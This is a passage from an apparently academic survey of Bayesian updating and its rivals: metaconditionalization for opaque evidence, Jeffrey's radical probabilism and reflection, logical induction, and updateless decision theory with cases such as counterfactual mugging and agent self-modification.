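new credence in H = old credence in H given that E is the strongest thing the agent learns

Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, calls this rule metaconditionalization. The proof applies Greaves and Wallace's theorem to a different partition, made up of claims of the form "E is the strongest thing I learn". These claims always form a partition because, even when the things an agent might learn overlap, exactly one of them will be the strongest thing she learns. The theorem then supports conditionalizing on whichever of these claims is true.

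The two rules agree whenever the agent is certain that, for each E she might learn, she will learn E if and only if E is true. Schoenfield shows that this condition holds exactly when the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and the agent is sure that whatever she learns will be true. If someone were simply going to tell the visitor whether the wall was white, she would learn "not white" in both a and b. The fact that she had learned it would then rule out no more possibilities than the claim itself, so either rule would give red sandalwood a credence of 1/2.

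In the original case they differ. The table gives her credence in red sandalwood under each rule, the average squared distance of that credence from the truth, and the value of being offered the bet after looking.

| Rule | In a | In b | In c | Average penalty | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0p |
| Conditionalize | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.17 | −20p |
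| Metaconditionalize | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33p |

Conditionalizing makes this credence more accurate on average than ignoring the evidence does, but an agent who conditionalizes loses money on the bet. Metaconditionalization does better in both accuracy and betting. Matthias Hild had reached the same rule in 1998 through a betting argument. Zendejas Medina reports that Hild showed it to be the only update plan that protects an agent from a Dutch book when evidence may be opaque.

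### Whether anyone could follow that rule

The perfect score should arouse suspicion. If the wall is ordinary wood with perfume on it, metaconditionalization makes the visitor certain of this, even though the wall smells of sandalwood and nothing she has learned rules out sandalwood. In this example, metaconditionalization gives exactly the same credences as the rule "be certain of whatever is true", which Greaves and Wallace had to set aside because no agent can follow it.

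Das adds that it makes her disregard evidence. In a, she learns that the wall is red. This rules out one of the two ways the wall might not be red sandalwood and none of the ways it might be, so it should count in favour of red sandalwood. But her credence in red sandalwood drops to zero.

Schoenfield replies that the theory is about ideal processing of information, not ideal possession of it. An agent who metaconditionalizes takes what she has learned, puts "I learned that" in front of it, and conditionalizes on the result. Metaconditionalization never requires her to have different credences in two situations where she has learned the same thing, whereas the rule of believing every truth does. Bayesians already expect an ideal agent to be certain of everything her evidence entails, which no human could be.

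Aaron Bronfman suggested considering only rules that the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield objects that an agent may be wrong about her own abilities. Suppose a parent reasonably but wrongly believes that she will be certain her child is the best player on the team no matter what happens. If the rules open to her depend on that belief, she ought to remain certain even after watching the child play badly, although she is capable of recognizing how badly the child played.

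On Schoenfield's account, an ideal agent endorses its updating rule as fully as Greaves and Wallace said it would, but the rule is metaconditionalization. That rule requires anyone who learns something to become certain that she has learned it, and externalists deny this requirement. Schoenfield's conclusion is conditional, so they can reject the rule by giving up the claim that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy. Das's argument lets them keep conditionalization, but they must then admit that in cases like the visitor's, a rational agent may have reason to avoid free evidence, and such an agent would replace its rule if it could.

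### Plans for what one has learned

Zendejas Medina thinks externalists can keep conditionalization by being more careful about when a plan applies to an agent. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. The next card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their betting makes her think she is behind. She isn't irrational if she doesn't raise, because a plan applies to her only once she has learned that its condition holds.

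In a, the visitor has learned that the wall is red, so she is bound by her plan for the wall's being red. She hasn't learned that this is all she has learned, so a plan with that condition doesn't bind her, even if it was the best plan to have. Zendejas Medina proves that the best plan for the wall's being red is to conditionalize on its being red, whether or not the evidence is transparent. The argument assumes that learning E gives an agent no reason to revise her plans for E. If someone decides in the evening that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rains, it would be odd for them to change their mind in the morning because it is raining.

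This is a convincing account of what the visitor should do once she is in the room, but it does less to support self-endorsement. She plans to take the bet if the wall is red, and given that it is red, the bet is worth 10p. She also plans to take the bet if the wall is sandalwood, and given that it is sandalwood, the bet is again worth 10p. The two plans cover every possibility, so she always bets, yet always betting is worth −20p. The values differ because b, the only case in which she wins, falls under both plans. Zendejas Medina recognizes that plans with overlapping conditions don't combine into one overall plan, and evaluates each separately. The visitor can therefore approve of each of her responses and still choose a different policy if she could choose a whole policy in advance.

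### Allowing for mistakes

In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow proposes a third rule, for agents who may respond wrongly to their evidence without noticing. He imagines a person in a room with a screen and several buttons. The screen shows what experience has taught her, and each button sets her credences in a different way. She tries to press the button that matches the screen, but her hands shake, and she can't tell afterwards whether she succeeded. She can't choose which button goes down, but she can choose in advance what each one does. To maximize expected accuracy, a button should set her credences by asking what the screen probably showed, given that this button went down:

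credence in H after the response to E = sum over F of [old credence in H given that experience taught F × old credence that experience taught F given that she makes the response to E]

Suppose the visitor always responds correctly when the wall has fooled one of her senses. When it really is red sandalwood, she responds correctly 80 per cent of the time, as if she had learned only the colour 10 per cent of the time, and as if she had learned only the material the other 10 per cent. The response meant for "it is red" then occurs every time in a and one time in ten in b, so her credence in red sandalwood after that response should be 1/11. Conditionalization would have made it 1/2 and metaconditionalization 0. She bets only after the response meant for "it is red sandalwood", which is the only one that makes her certain, so looking is worth 0.8 × 1/3 × £1, or about 27p. Her later credences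 average 1/3, as the reflection principle requires, so she can't use this rule to deceive herself.

This agent can be uncertain of her evidence and still approve of her updating. But the rule she endorses depends on how likely she thinks each mistake is, and it becomes metaconditionalization if she becomes certain that she won't make any. Zendejas Medina objects that uncertainty about one's evidence should be reasonable even for someone who never makes mistakes. Schultheis objects that the argument assumes the agent can't be mistaken about her own response, when externalists should expect mistakes there too.

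Schultheis also distinguishes following a rule from adopting it, where adopting a rule means planning to follow it. Suppose someone glances at a distant clock with no markings when it is 4:05. Her evidence is that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06, but she takes the time to be between 4:05 and 4:07 and conditionalizes on that. She has adopted conditionalization without following it. Schoenfield's theorem compares the credences agents would have if they followed each rule, so it doesn't settle which rule a fallible agent should adopt.

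Schultheis nevertheless argues against adopting conditionalization. The alternative is to condition on having learned E and having identified one's evidence correctly. Schoenfield's theorem shows that if an agent is certain she will identify her evidence correctly, this alternative has strictly higher expected accuracy wherever it differs from conditionalization. The expected accuracy of adopting either rule changes smoothly as her confidence falls, so the alternative must still have higher expected accuracy in some range just below certainty.

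For the visitor that range could be wide. If she misidentifies her evidence 10 per cent of the time, and both mistakes are equally likely, the average penalty for her credence in red sandalwood is 0.07 under Schultheis's alternative and 0.20 under conditionalization. The alternative does better until her chance of error reaches one half. But it is hard to see how she could be right so often when the three walls look and smell the same. If she always took herself to have learned that the wall was red sandalwood, either rule would make her certain of it every time. Her average penalty would be 0.67, and she would do much better to ignore her senses. Schultheis's argument is strongest for agents who can nearly always identify their evidence, which people can't do in the illusions that make externalism attractive.

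### Losing track of who one is

The visitor's problem comes from conditionalizing on evidence about the outside world. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, finds a similar problem with the view that people should always fit their beliefs to their present evidence, including evidence about who and where they are.

On Monday a woman starts building a duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Friday she switches it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. If her evidence depends only on what happens inside her, it now fits the duplicate as well as it fits her. If it also favours neither possibility, she should be about 50 per cent confident that she is the brain in the vat. Schwarz argues that she should remain confident that she is an ordinary person. She knew all week that the duplicate was coming, and she never thought its arrival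 would be a reason to doubt who she was.

If she does start to doubt it, she can predictably lose money. In a version where she duplicates her whole body and its surroundings, she pays 90 cents at the start for a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school. When the copy is finished, she is no longer sure that she has a past, so she sells the ticket back for 60 cents. She could also manipulate her own beliefs. If she were afraid that a lump in her neck was cancer, she could have someone make a hundred copies of her, all with harmless lumps, and then become confident that she was one of the copies. An externalist might say that her evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, but this doesn't help if the copy is a complete person in a copy of her kitchen. To rule that out, her evidence would have to include facts about her past that make no difference to how anything is now.

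On Monday, she would choose to carry her old beliefs forward, and Schwarz thinks she would be right to, even though her evidence on Friday no longer supports them. The choice is good for her but not for the duplicate, which will be just as confident that it went to school if it reasons the same way. Schwarz's tests also make it harder to defend the visitor who conditionalizes on opaque evidence, since she too accepts a sure loss and can arrange to believe what she likes.

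## The view that an agent can endorse belief changes that are not Bayesian

Externalists and their critics disagree about what the visitor learns when she looks at the wall, but most of them assume that she learns some proposition with certainty. Jeffrey rejects that assumption in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. On his view, which he called radical probabilism, people can learn from experience without becoming certain of anything, and conditionalization is only one reasonable way to change one's mind.

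### Learning without certainty

Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and she knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Her credence in each is 0.5. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to 0.9. Something definite about the sound justifies the change, but she couldn't put it into words or recognize an accurate description of it. She may be certain that she heard a man reading Shakespeare, but that leaves out everything that made her think of Gielgud. So she has no suitable proposition to conditionalize on. Jeffrey thinks that much ordinary learning is like this, including how we recognize friends' faces and handwriting.

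He offers a more general rule for such cases. Divide the possibilities into a partition, and let experience set the new credence in each part E. Then:

new credence in H = sum over E of [new credence in E × old credence in H given E]

Suppose the listener also wonders whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh, who was married to Olivier. Say her credence in this is 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud, so her overall credence is 0.5 before the recording starts. After she hears the voice, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the voice had made her certain that the reader was Gielgud, the formula would have given 0.1, as conditionalization would.

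Jeffrey doesn't recommend his rule for every occasion, because it is correct only if the experience leaves the agent's credences given each E unchanged, a condition he calls rigidity. If the reader had stopped to dedicate a sonnet to Leigh, the listener would have become more confident that he loved Leigh given each actor he might be, so she would have needed a different calculation. Conditionalization also requires rigidity, and the agent must become certain of E as well.

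Rigidity is easy to satisfy. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each of them some credence, she can divide them so finely that any change fits the rule, even one caused by a blow to the head. Jeffrey remarks that using the finest division is starting from scratch. The listener can use his rule to work out the consequences of a change in credence, but not to judge whether the change was a good one.

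The listener can still ask whether it is worth hearing the recording before she acts. Suppose she can make a bet that wins £1 if the reader is Gielgud and loses £2 if he is Olivier. At a credence of 0.5 in Gielgud, the bet is worth −50p, so she would decline. She thinks listening is equally likely to leave her with a credence of 0.9 or 0.1. At 0.9 the bet is worth 70p and she would take it. At 0.1 she would decline, so listening is worth 35p on average.

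Graves extended Good's theorem to cases like this. As Skyrms explains the proof, although the listener can't describe the sounds she might hear, she can describe how they might affect her. She can treat "my credence in Gielgud will be 0.9" as though it were the evidence, and Good's argument still works. This requires her to expect her credences to change by Jeffrey's rule, so that her new credences about the reader fix all the others. Her present credence in Gielgud, given that she will end up at 0.9, must also be 0.9. If she thought she was inclined to hear Gielgud in every trained voice, this conditional credence would be lower, and the bet would be worth less than 70p.

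*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* reaches a similar result while demanding less of the agent. It uses virtual evidence, which specifies only how strongly an experience favours one hypothesis over another. Here the experience favours Gielgud by nine to one. The agent calculates the value of listening from her prior credences about which virtual evidence she will get.

### Trusting one's later credences

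We can't assess the listener by asking whether she conditionalized on her evidence, because she can't state that evidence as a proposition. But before the recording starts, she can ask whether she would defer to the credences she will have afterwards. The reflection principle expresses this attitude. van Fraassen (1995) generalizes a version that he had defended in an earlier paper, *Belief and the Will*:

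present credence in H, given that one's later credence in H will be r = r

Skyrms uses a similar condition to identify the changes that an agent regards as learning, and derives a simpler formula from it:

present credence in H = expected value of one's later credence in H

This is often called the martingale condition, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The listener satisfies it, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she expected her later credence to average 0.7, and trusted that later credence, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

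The martingale condition is weaker than van Fraassen's. The gambler with Khan's worm in his brain now has credence 0.5 in the horse, which will fall to 0.2 after a favourable tip and rise to 0.8 after an unfavourable one. His later credence still averages 0.5, so he satisfies the martingale condition. But if it rises to 0.8, the tip must have been unfavourable, so his present credence in the horse, given that rise, is only 0.2. He therefore violates van Fraassen's principle, and he is right not to trust his later opinion. Skyrms's extension of Good's theorem needs the stronger condition because the gambler satisfies the martingale condition and yet expects to lose by listening to the tip.

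Skyrms assumes nothing else about what causes the change in belief. The agent may be in a situation so new that she has no idea what to expect, or she may just sit and think. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that 2,021 is prime, and after a few minutes' arithmetic finds that it is 43 × 47. She has observed nothing about the outside world that bears on the question. The laws of probability required her to give the claim a credence of 0 from the start, because it is mathematically false. But if she thought she had a 30 per cent chance of finding that the number was prime and a 70 per cent chance of finding that it wasn't, she satisfied the reflection principle and had good reason to trust whatever she concluded.

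*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) connects reflection with three things we might want from learning. The agent should expect learning to make her beliefs more accurate and her decisions better, and it shouldn't expose her to a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Defenders of conditionalization claim these advantages for their rule. Radical probabilists can therefore keep them as standards for learning without requiring that the agent become certain of a proposition.

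### When a change is conditionalization in disguise

Huttegger's main result concerns changes of belief that don't look like conditionalization. Let P be an agent's prior, and let P₁ to Pₙ be the sets of credences she might have later. He proves that one can represent the change as conditionalization, on some richer set of possibilities, if and only if there are weights B₁ to Bₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every possibility ω:

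P(ω) = B₁P₁(ω) + … + BₙPₙ(ω)

In other words, her prior must be a weighted average of her possible later credences. For the listener, we can build the richer set by attaching an imaginary label, "up" or "down", to each possibility:

| | Up | Down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gielgud | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Olivier | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Conditionalizing on "up" gives the listener a credence of 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 in Gielgud, and conditionalizing on "down" gives her 0.1. She therefore passes the test, although she has no proposition of her own to conditionalize on. The visitor with the red wall fails it, even though she conditionalizes on everything she learns, because her credence in red sandalwood is certain to rise from 1/3 to at least 1/2, and credences of at least 1/2 can't average 1/3. Huttegger takes this kind of failure as a sign that the change is not really learning, though he doesn't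 think the case against such evidence is decisive.

Lewis replied to Jeffrey that conditionalization was for ideal subjects and Jeffrey's rule for fallible people. Huttegger thinks his theorem makes this contrast less sharp. If the listener passes the test, an ideal counterpart could reach the same credences by conditionalizing.

But a change can pass the test without being trustworthy, because the labels need not stand for anything the agent could have learned. The gambler with the worm passes the test, and so does an agent in Huttegger's own example. She may end up with either of two sets of credences, and whichever she has, she will be 90 per cent confident that she has the other.

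### Drink, forgetting and foreseen mistakes

Most philosophers reject reflection as a requirement on every change of belief. Suppose a woman is on her way to a pub to play darts against the landlord at midnight. She thinks there is an even chance that by then she will have drunk enough to be 90 per cent confident of winning. Her present credence that she will win, given that she becomes so confident, is 0.1. This is sensible, but van Fraassen's reflection formula requires it to be 0.9. His critics mostly relied on cases like this, often modelled on Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement.

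Forgetting causes the same difficulty. Someone who has just eaten soup is certain of it, but a year from now her credence that she had soup today may be only 0.1, based on how often she eats it. She shouldn't lower her credence now to match it. Neth's Ann is also right not to defer to the credences she would have if she committed the gambler's fallacy.

Skyrms avoids these cases by applying reflection only to changes that the agent regards as learning. This makes the principle less informative, because the agent can't use it to discover which changes to trust. But it still describes what trusting them involves, which is useful for the question of self-endorsement. The woman going to the pub violates reflection about her midnight opinions, which she doesn't endorse.

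In *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen had argued for the unrestricted principle by describing a series of bets that seemed to guarantee a loss for anyone who violated it. Suppose a bookmaker offers the woman two trades early in the evening. He buys from her, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if she wins at darts, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her credence in winning reaches 0.9. They also each stake 40p on whether her credence will reach 0.9, with her betting that it will. Both trades are fair by her present credences. If her credence reaches 0.9, he sells her an identical ticket at midnight for 90p. The tickets' payouts cancel out, so she loses 80p on the tickets, wins 40p on the other bet, and is 40p worse off. If her credence doesn't reach 0.9, she loses the 40p bet.

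Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that this works only if the bookmaker can tell exactly how confident she is at midnight. If he mistakes her for sober, he won't offer her the second ticket. If she then loses the game, she will keep his 10p and be owed 40p on the other bet, so she will be 50p ahead. Letting her tell him her credence doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes about their own opinions. Rescorla mentions a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but persuades himself that he isn't confident of it.

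Rescorla also shows that no cleverer set of bets guarantees a loss for an agent who violates reflection, provided her credences obey the laws of probability and she conditionalizes. This holds at least when the agent and the bookmaker both become certain of the same member of a partition, even if that member is false. In that setting, an agent who updates in any other way is exposed to a sure loss. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't commit anyone to van Fraassen's principle, though Rescorla leaves open whether the argument succeeds.

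One might object that van Fraassen's bets are certain to lose the agent money if the bookmaker does in fact know her credence. Rescorla replies that a loss counts as sure only if the agent can see no way to avoid it. Someone who doubts that the morning star is the evening star can bet that it isn't without accepting a sure loss in this sense, even though she wins in no possible world. Rescorla's result doesn't cover memory loss, or experiences like the listener's that leave her certain of nothing relevant. Those cases matter most to radical probabilists, so his argument defeats one defence of unrestricted reflection but doesn't settle what the listener should do.

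Rescorla thinks that people can reasonably distrust even their present credences. In an example he takes from Roush, a witness to a crime knows that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. She may reasonably think that if her own credence in the suspect's guilt is 0.95, the chance of guilt is lower than that. She can hold this attitude without immediately changing her mind because she doesn't know exactly what her credence is.

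### Reasons to depart from a Bayesian update

Jeffrey and Skyrms allow for learning that conditionalization doesn't describe. Demski argues in *Reflective Bayesianism* that an agent may also want to override the results of conditionalization. One reason is that it can learn by thinking. A Bayesian might admit that an expert has better credences and still deny that one can gain expertise without making observations. Demski finds no justification for this denial unless the agent has unlimited computing power, in which case it has already reached every conclusion it could reach by thinking.

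The agent may also lack a true hypothesis. Bayesian learning works best under realizability, the assumption that the agent gives some credence to the true hypothesis. When this assumption holds, the agent usually becomes confident of the true hypothesis quite quickly and can make the best decisions available. A weaker assumption is that one hypothesis is better than the others. For example, even if the universe is not a computer program, one program may predict it better than any other.

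Demski gives an example in which even the weaker assumption fails. An agent watches someone toss a coin and considers two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it lands heads 2/3 of the time. It starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. In fact the coin is fair. A head is twice as likely on the 2/3 hypothesis as on the 1/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them:

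odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(number of heads − number of tails)

With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero but also swings further and further in both directions, so the agent's odds never settle. After 100 tosses, there is a 48 per cent chance that the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses the chance is 94 per cent, and at some later time the agent will be just as sure of the other one. When it is nearly certain of the 2/3 hypothesis, it will pay about 67p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, although the ticket is worth 50p.

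The agent would do better to settle on equal credences in its two hypotheses, which would give the next toss an even chance of heads. It would do better still to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. It can't make either change by conditionalizing on the tosses. It can't add the fair-coin hypothesis this way because conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero.

It is less clear that the agent itself would choose these changes. The agent is certain that the coin is biased, and whichever of its two hypotheses is true, the odds would eventually converge on it. Going by its credences alone, it therefore expects to predict less well if it keeps the hypotheses equally probable. Reflection also gives it no reason to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. By the martingale condition, an agent that thinks it may later give that hypothesis some credence should give it some already.

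Demski's answer depends on the difference between using credences and believing that they are adequate. A simple Bayesian doesn't have to believe that one of its hypotheses is best. This is plausible for a person who remembers choosing two hypotheses because they were easy to work with. But she takes seriously a possibility that her stated credences give no weight, so her reason for departing from conditionalization comes from outside those credences.

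Her past forecasts could give her such a reason. An agent is calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80 per cent probability happen 80 per cent of the time. When the agent watching the coin gives heads a probability of about 2/3, heads comes up only half the time. The agent could notice this and move its forecasts towards 1/2, even if it had never considered that the coin might be fair. Demski thinks this may be a legitimate non-Bayesian change. But calibration can be hard to compute in complicated cases, and an agent may suspect that it is miscalibrated without knowing in which direction.

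### Logical induction

Researchers have developed a mathematical theory of agents that learn by thinking and come to trust their own later conclusions. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider algorithms that assign a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revise those probabilities each day. The probabilities serve as prices. If an algorithm gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.5, traders can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. Roughly, the algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

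Under this standard, unlike the one in Lewis's argument, a trader doesn't need to be certain of a profit, but it must be able to calculate its trades in a reasonable time. The algorithm can therefore be uncertain whether a large number is prime without being at fault, as long as it doesn't keep making mistakes that such a trader could exploit.

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computable algorithm can meet the standard. For any one trader, we can find prices at which it won't trade. The algorithm combines many traders into a "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets its prices so that the supertrader can't exploit them.

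To see how this leads to trust, suppose the algorithm's price for some kind of claim was regularly lower than its expected price a month later. A trader could keep profiting by buying such claims and selling them a month later. A logical inductor must eventually remove gaps like this, so its prices come to satisfy an approximate version of reflection. Its price for a claim also can't swing back and forth forever, as credences do in the coin example, because a trader could keep profiting by buying whenever the price fell below 40 cents and selling whenever it rose above 60 cents.

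A logical inductor comes to trust its own later calculations, but not the output of a damaged computer running it. It can therefore tell apart belief changes caused by further thought and those caused by impairment, such as drunkenness in a person. However, these guarantees hold only in the long run, and its probabilities can be unreasonable for an arbitrarily long finite time.

### Whether a richer prior would be enough

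A Bayesian can reply that the agent watching the coin should have started with a better prior. Suppose it had started with a credence of 0.01 that the coin was fair and divided the rest equally between the two biases. If heads and tails then came up equally often, conditionalization alone would raise its credence that the coin was fair to about 0.5 after 78 tosses and 0.99 after about 156.

This is convincing for the coin, because a fair coin is easy to think of and to calculate with. In general, a rich enough prior is much harder to provide. The Solomonoff prior gives some credence to every computer program that might be producing the agent's observations, and more to shorter programs, but no computer can calculate with it exactly. An agent that wants a complete model of the world among its hypotheses also needs enough computing power to run that model, although the agent is only a small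 part of the world. It could consider only programs it can run, but then it has no guarantee that one of them is best, and it may switch between them forever.

The agent also can't solve the problem by adding the hypothesis that all its other hypotheses are false. To conditionalize, it must know how likely each observation would be if a hypothesis were true, and "something I haven't thought of" doesn't specify any probabilities.

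Uncertainty about mathematics is even harder to handle this way. A prior that obeys the laws of probability already gives 2,021 no chance of being prime, so an agent can't construct the whole prior without first doing all the arithmetic. A Bayesian might appeal to Huttegger's theorem and say the agent's changes of mind are conditionalization on a richer set of possibilities. But that set may exist only in our description of the agent. In the listener's case, we made up the labels "up" and "down" to match her later credences, and she can't use them to work out what those credences should be.

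Lewis's ideal subject would have none of these problems, but a limited agent has to choose from the rules it can carry out. If it knows that its prior leaves out serious possibilities, it may reasonably prefer a rule that lets it revise the prior when its predictions are wrong.

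## The view that an agent should choose its policy before seeing the evidence

Defenders of the updateless view are more concerned with what an agent does after an experience than with what it should believe, the question on which externalists and radical probabilists disagree with orthodox Bayesians. In their cases, an agent gets clear evidence, conditionalizes on it correctly and picks the best act by its new credences. Yet by its own prior, it does worse on average than an agent that chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it.

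### When others respond to the policy

Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in a desert without money. A driver stops, but she will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her £1,000 when they get there, and nothing will force him to pay. Suppose rescue is worth £1 million to him, and she predicts people correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Once he is in town he is safe, and paying would only cost him £1,000, so if he updates on where he is before choosing, he won't pay. The driver will probably foresee this and leave him behind, so by his prior, choosing this way is worth 0.01 × £1,000,000 = £10,000. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × £999,000 = £989,010. Paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time.

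He makes no mistake about the facts, since he really is in town when he believes he is. To see where Good's proof breaks, we can write the value of a policy like this:

value of policy = sum over E of [credence in E given the policy × expected utility given E and the policy]

Good assumed that an agent's response to one piece of evidence affects only that column of the table. The gambler's chance of a favourable tip was 0.5 whatever he would do with it, so he could pick the best act in each column separately. But if the hitchhiker decides not to pay, he cuts his chance of getting to town from 0.99 to 0.01, while raising the value of being there from £999,000 to £1 million.

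In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), the probabilities stay fixed and the payoffs depend on the policy. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
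|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that conditionalizes on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. Omega could have predicted this, so the agent would have got nothing after heads either. By its own prior, the agent would do $4,950 better on average with a policy of paying.

If the agent had known about the game beforehand, it could have signed a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it refused to pay. Nesov excludes this by supposing that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Omega will also never come back, so the agent can't pay to earn a reputation.

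One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offers a more familiar version. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers think you should pay Bob back, and that you should therefore pay Omega too. Others reply that repaying Bob preserves a friendship and encourages him to do you more favours, reasons that Nesov's case leaves out.

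### Having information without acting on it

An agent that updates before choosing has a reason to avoid learning how the coin landed. If Omega let it answer without looking at the coin, it would agree to pay, so staying ignorant is worth up to $4,950 to it.

An updateless agent that sees the coin landed tails becomes certain of it and would bet heavily on it. It still pays the $100, because paying was part of the best policy as judged before it saw the coin. It also acts on evidence when doing so is part of the best policy. The car buyer's best policy of the four was to buy only if the car passed, so an updateless buyer would still listen to the mechanic and act on his verdict.

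Choosing a policy in advance restores a version of Good's theorem. An agent that looks at the evidence can still adopt a policy of doing the same thing whatever it sees, so its best policy is at least as good as the best one available without looking. This assumes that looking uses no resources and that nobody acts on whether the agent looks or is expected to look. Schwarz's predictor violates the second assumption, because she filled the boxes according to whether she expected the agent to check the weather. In that case, an updateless agent would not check.

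### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a program that receives all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The agent considers what would follow, everywhere in the world, if the program returned one output for that input instead of another. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to tails determines both whether it hands over $100 after tails and what Omega predicts after heads. The agent pays because it weights both consequences by its prior.

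The program never sets the probability of an excluded possibility to zero. But if its output makes no difference to some possibility, that possibility adds the same amount to the value of every output, so the program can ignore it. This is why an updateless agent usually behaves like a Bayesian. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn containing five red and five white, and before each draw the program gives a probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. If the first ball is red, the next forecast is 4/9, as it would be for an agent that conditionalized.

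There are two main versions of updateless decision theory, or UDT, both of which calculate expected utility with the prior:

- UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given that the agent responds to that observation in that way.
- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, taking the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it.

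Dai introduced the second version in 2010 because an agent using the first can fail to coordinate its own responses. For example, it may press the red button both times because each time it expects to press red the other time.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of Nesov's case to show when an updateless agent should act as though it had updated. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses before the toss that counts. Suppose Omega, after heads, asks what the agent would have done after tails if it had seen the same demonstration. With Nesov's stakes, the agent should pay unless the demonstration raises its credence in tails above 100/101. A hundred tails in a row would raise it to 101/102, so the agent would refuse.

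Suppose instead that Omega, after heads, bases the reward on how often the agent would pay, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. The agent should then pay even after seeing a hundred tails, because its response to that demonstration affects the reward it would get after other demonstrations. So whether the agent should act on the evidence depends on what Omega's prediction covers.

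### What an ordinary agent would turn itself into

Agents that update on evidence have some reason to change themselves. The LessWrong entry *updateless decision theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay Omega, but would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. If they could rewrite their own code, they might become agents that pay.

The successor a causal agent would create depends on when it rewrites itself. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at seven o'clock and will face Newcomb's problem at nine. If the predictor is going to examine its code at eight, the agent creates a successor that takes only the closed box, since this will cause the predictor to fill it. But if the predictor examined the code at six, nothing the agent does at seven can change what is in the box, so it creates a successor that takes both boxes. A good predictor would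 have foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* discusses the successor made by an agent that follows causal decision theory. It says this successor treats the moment of its creation as magically significant, because it cares about predictions based on its own code but not about equally accurate predictions based on its maker's code.

An agent can't foresee every problem it might face, but it could make a general commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes one in which the agent, when it meets a problem, follows whatever policy it would have wanted to commit to at the outset, had it known about the problem then. An agent that makes this commitment on Wednesday will pay Omega if the coin lands tails on Thursday, but not if it already knew on Tuesday that the coin had landed tails. It judges policies by its Wednesday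 credences, whereas Dai's agent uses its original prior. An ordinary agent therefore has a reason to stop updating for some purposes, but no reason to undo the updating it has already done.

### When an agent would leave itself alone

Demski and colleagues ask whether an updateless agent would want to change itself. Earlier researchers had studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and found that such an agent has trouble approving of a successor that reasons as it does. This is because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle.

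If the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, such as a robot's plan to alter its circuits with a soldering iron, there is another policy on which the robot only pretends to use the iron but later behaves exactly as the altered robot would have. The two policies have the same value because the outward behaviour is the same.

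They call the condition about outward behaviour a fairness assumption. In a fair problem, an agent may be punished for walking east, since it could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in C++. They think any result of this kind needs an assumption like this, because otherwise agents could be punished for staying as they are.

They find this first result unsatisfying. The agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. Real agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises, and can't say in advance what they will conclude. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, and they sketch a proof that it too never strictly prefers to modify itself, given five assumptions:

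| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each change alters one response to one other observation, and can't force further changes. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Making a change is worth as much as pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects a choice that it will reach by maximizing to be worth at least as much as the best one it could specify now. |
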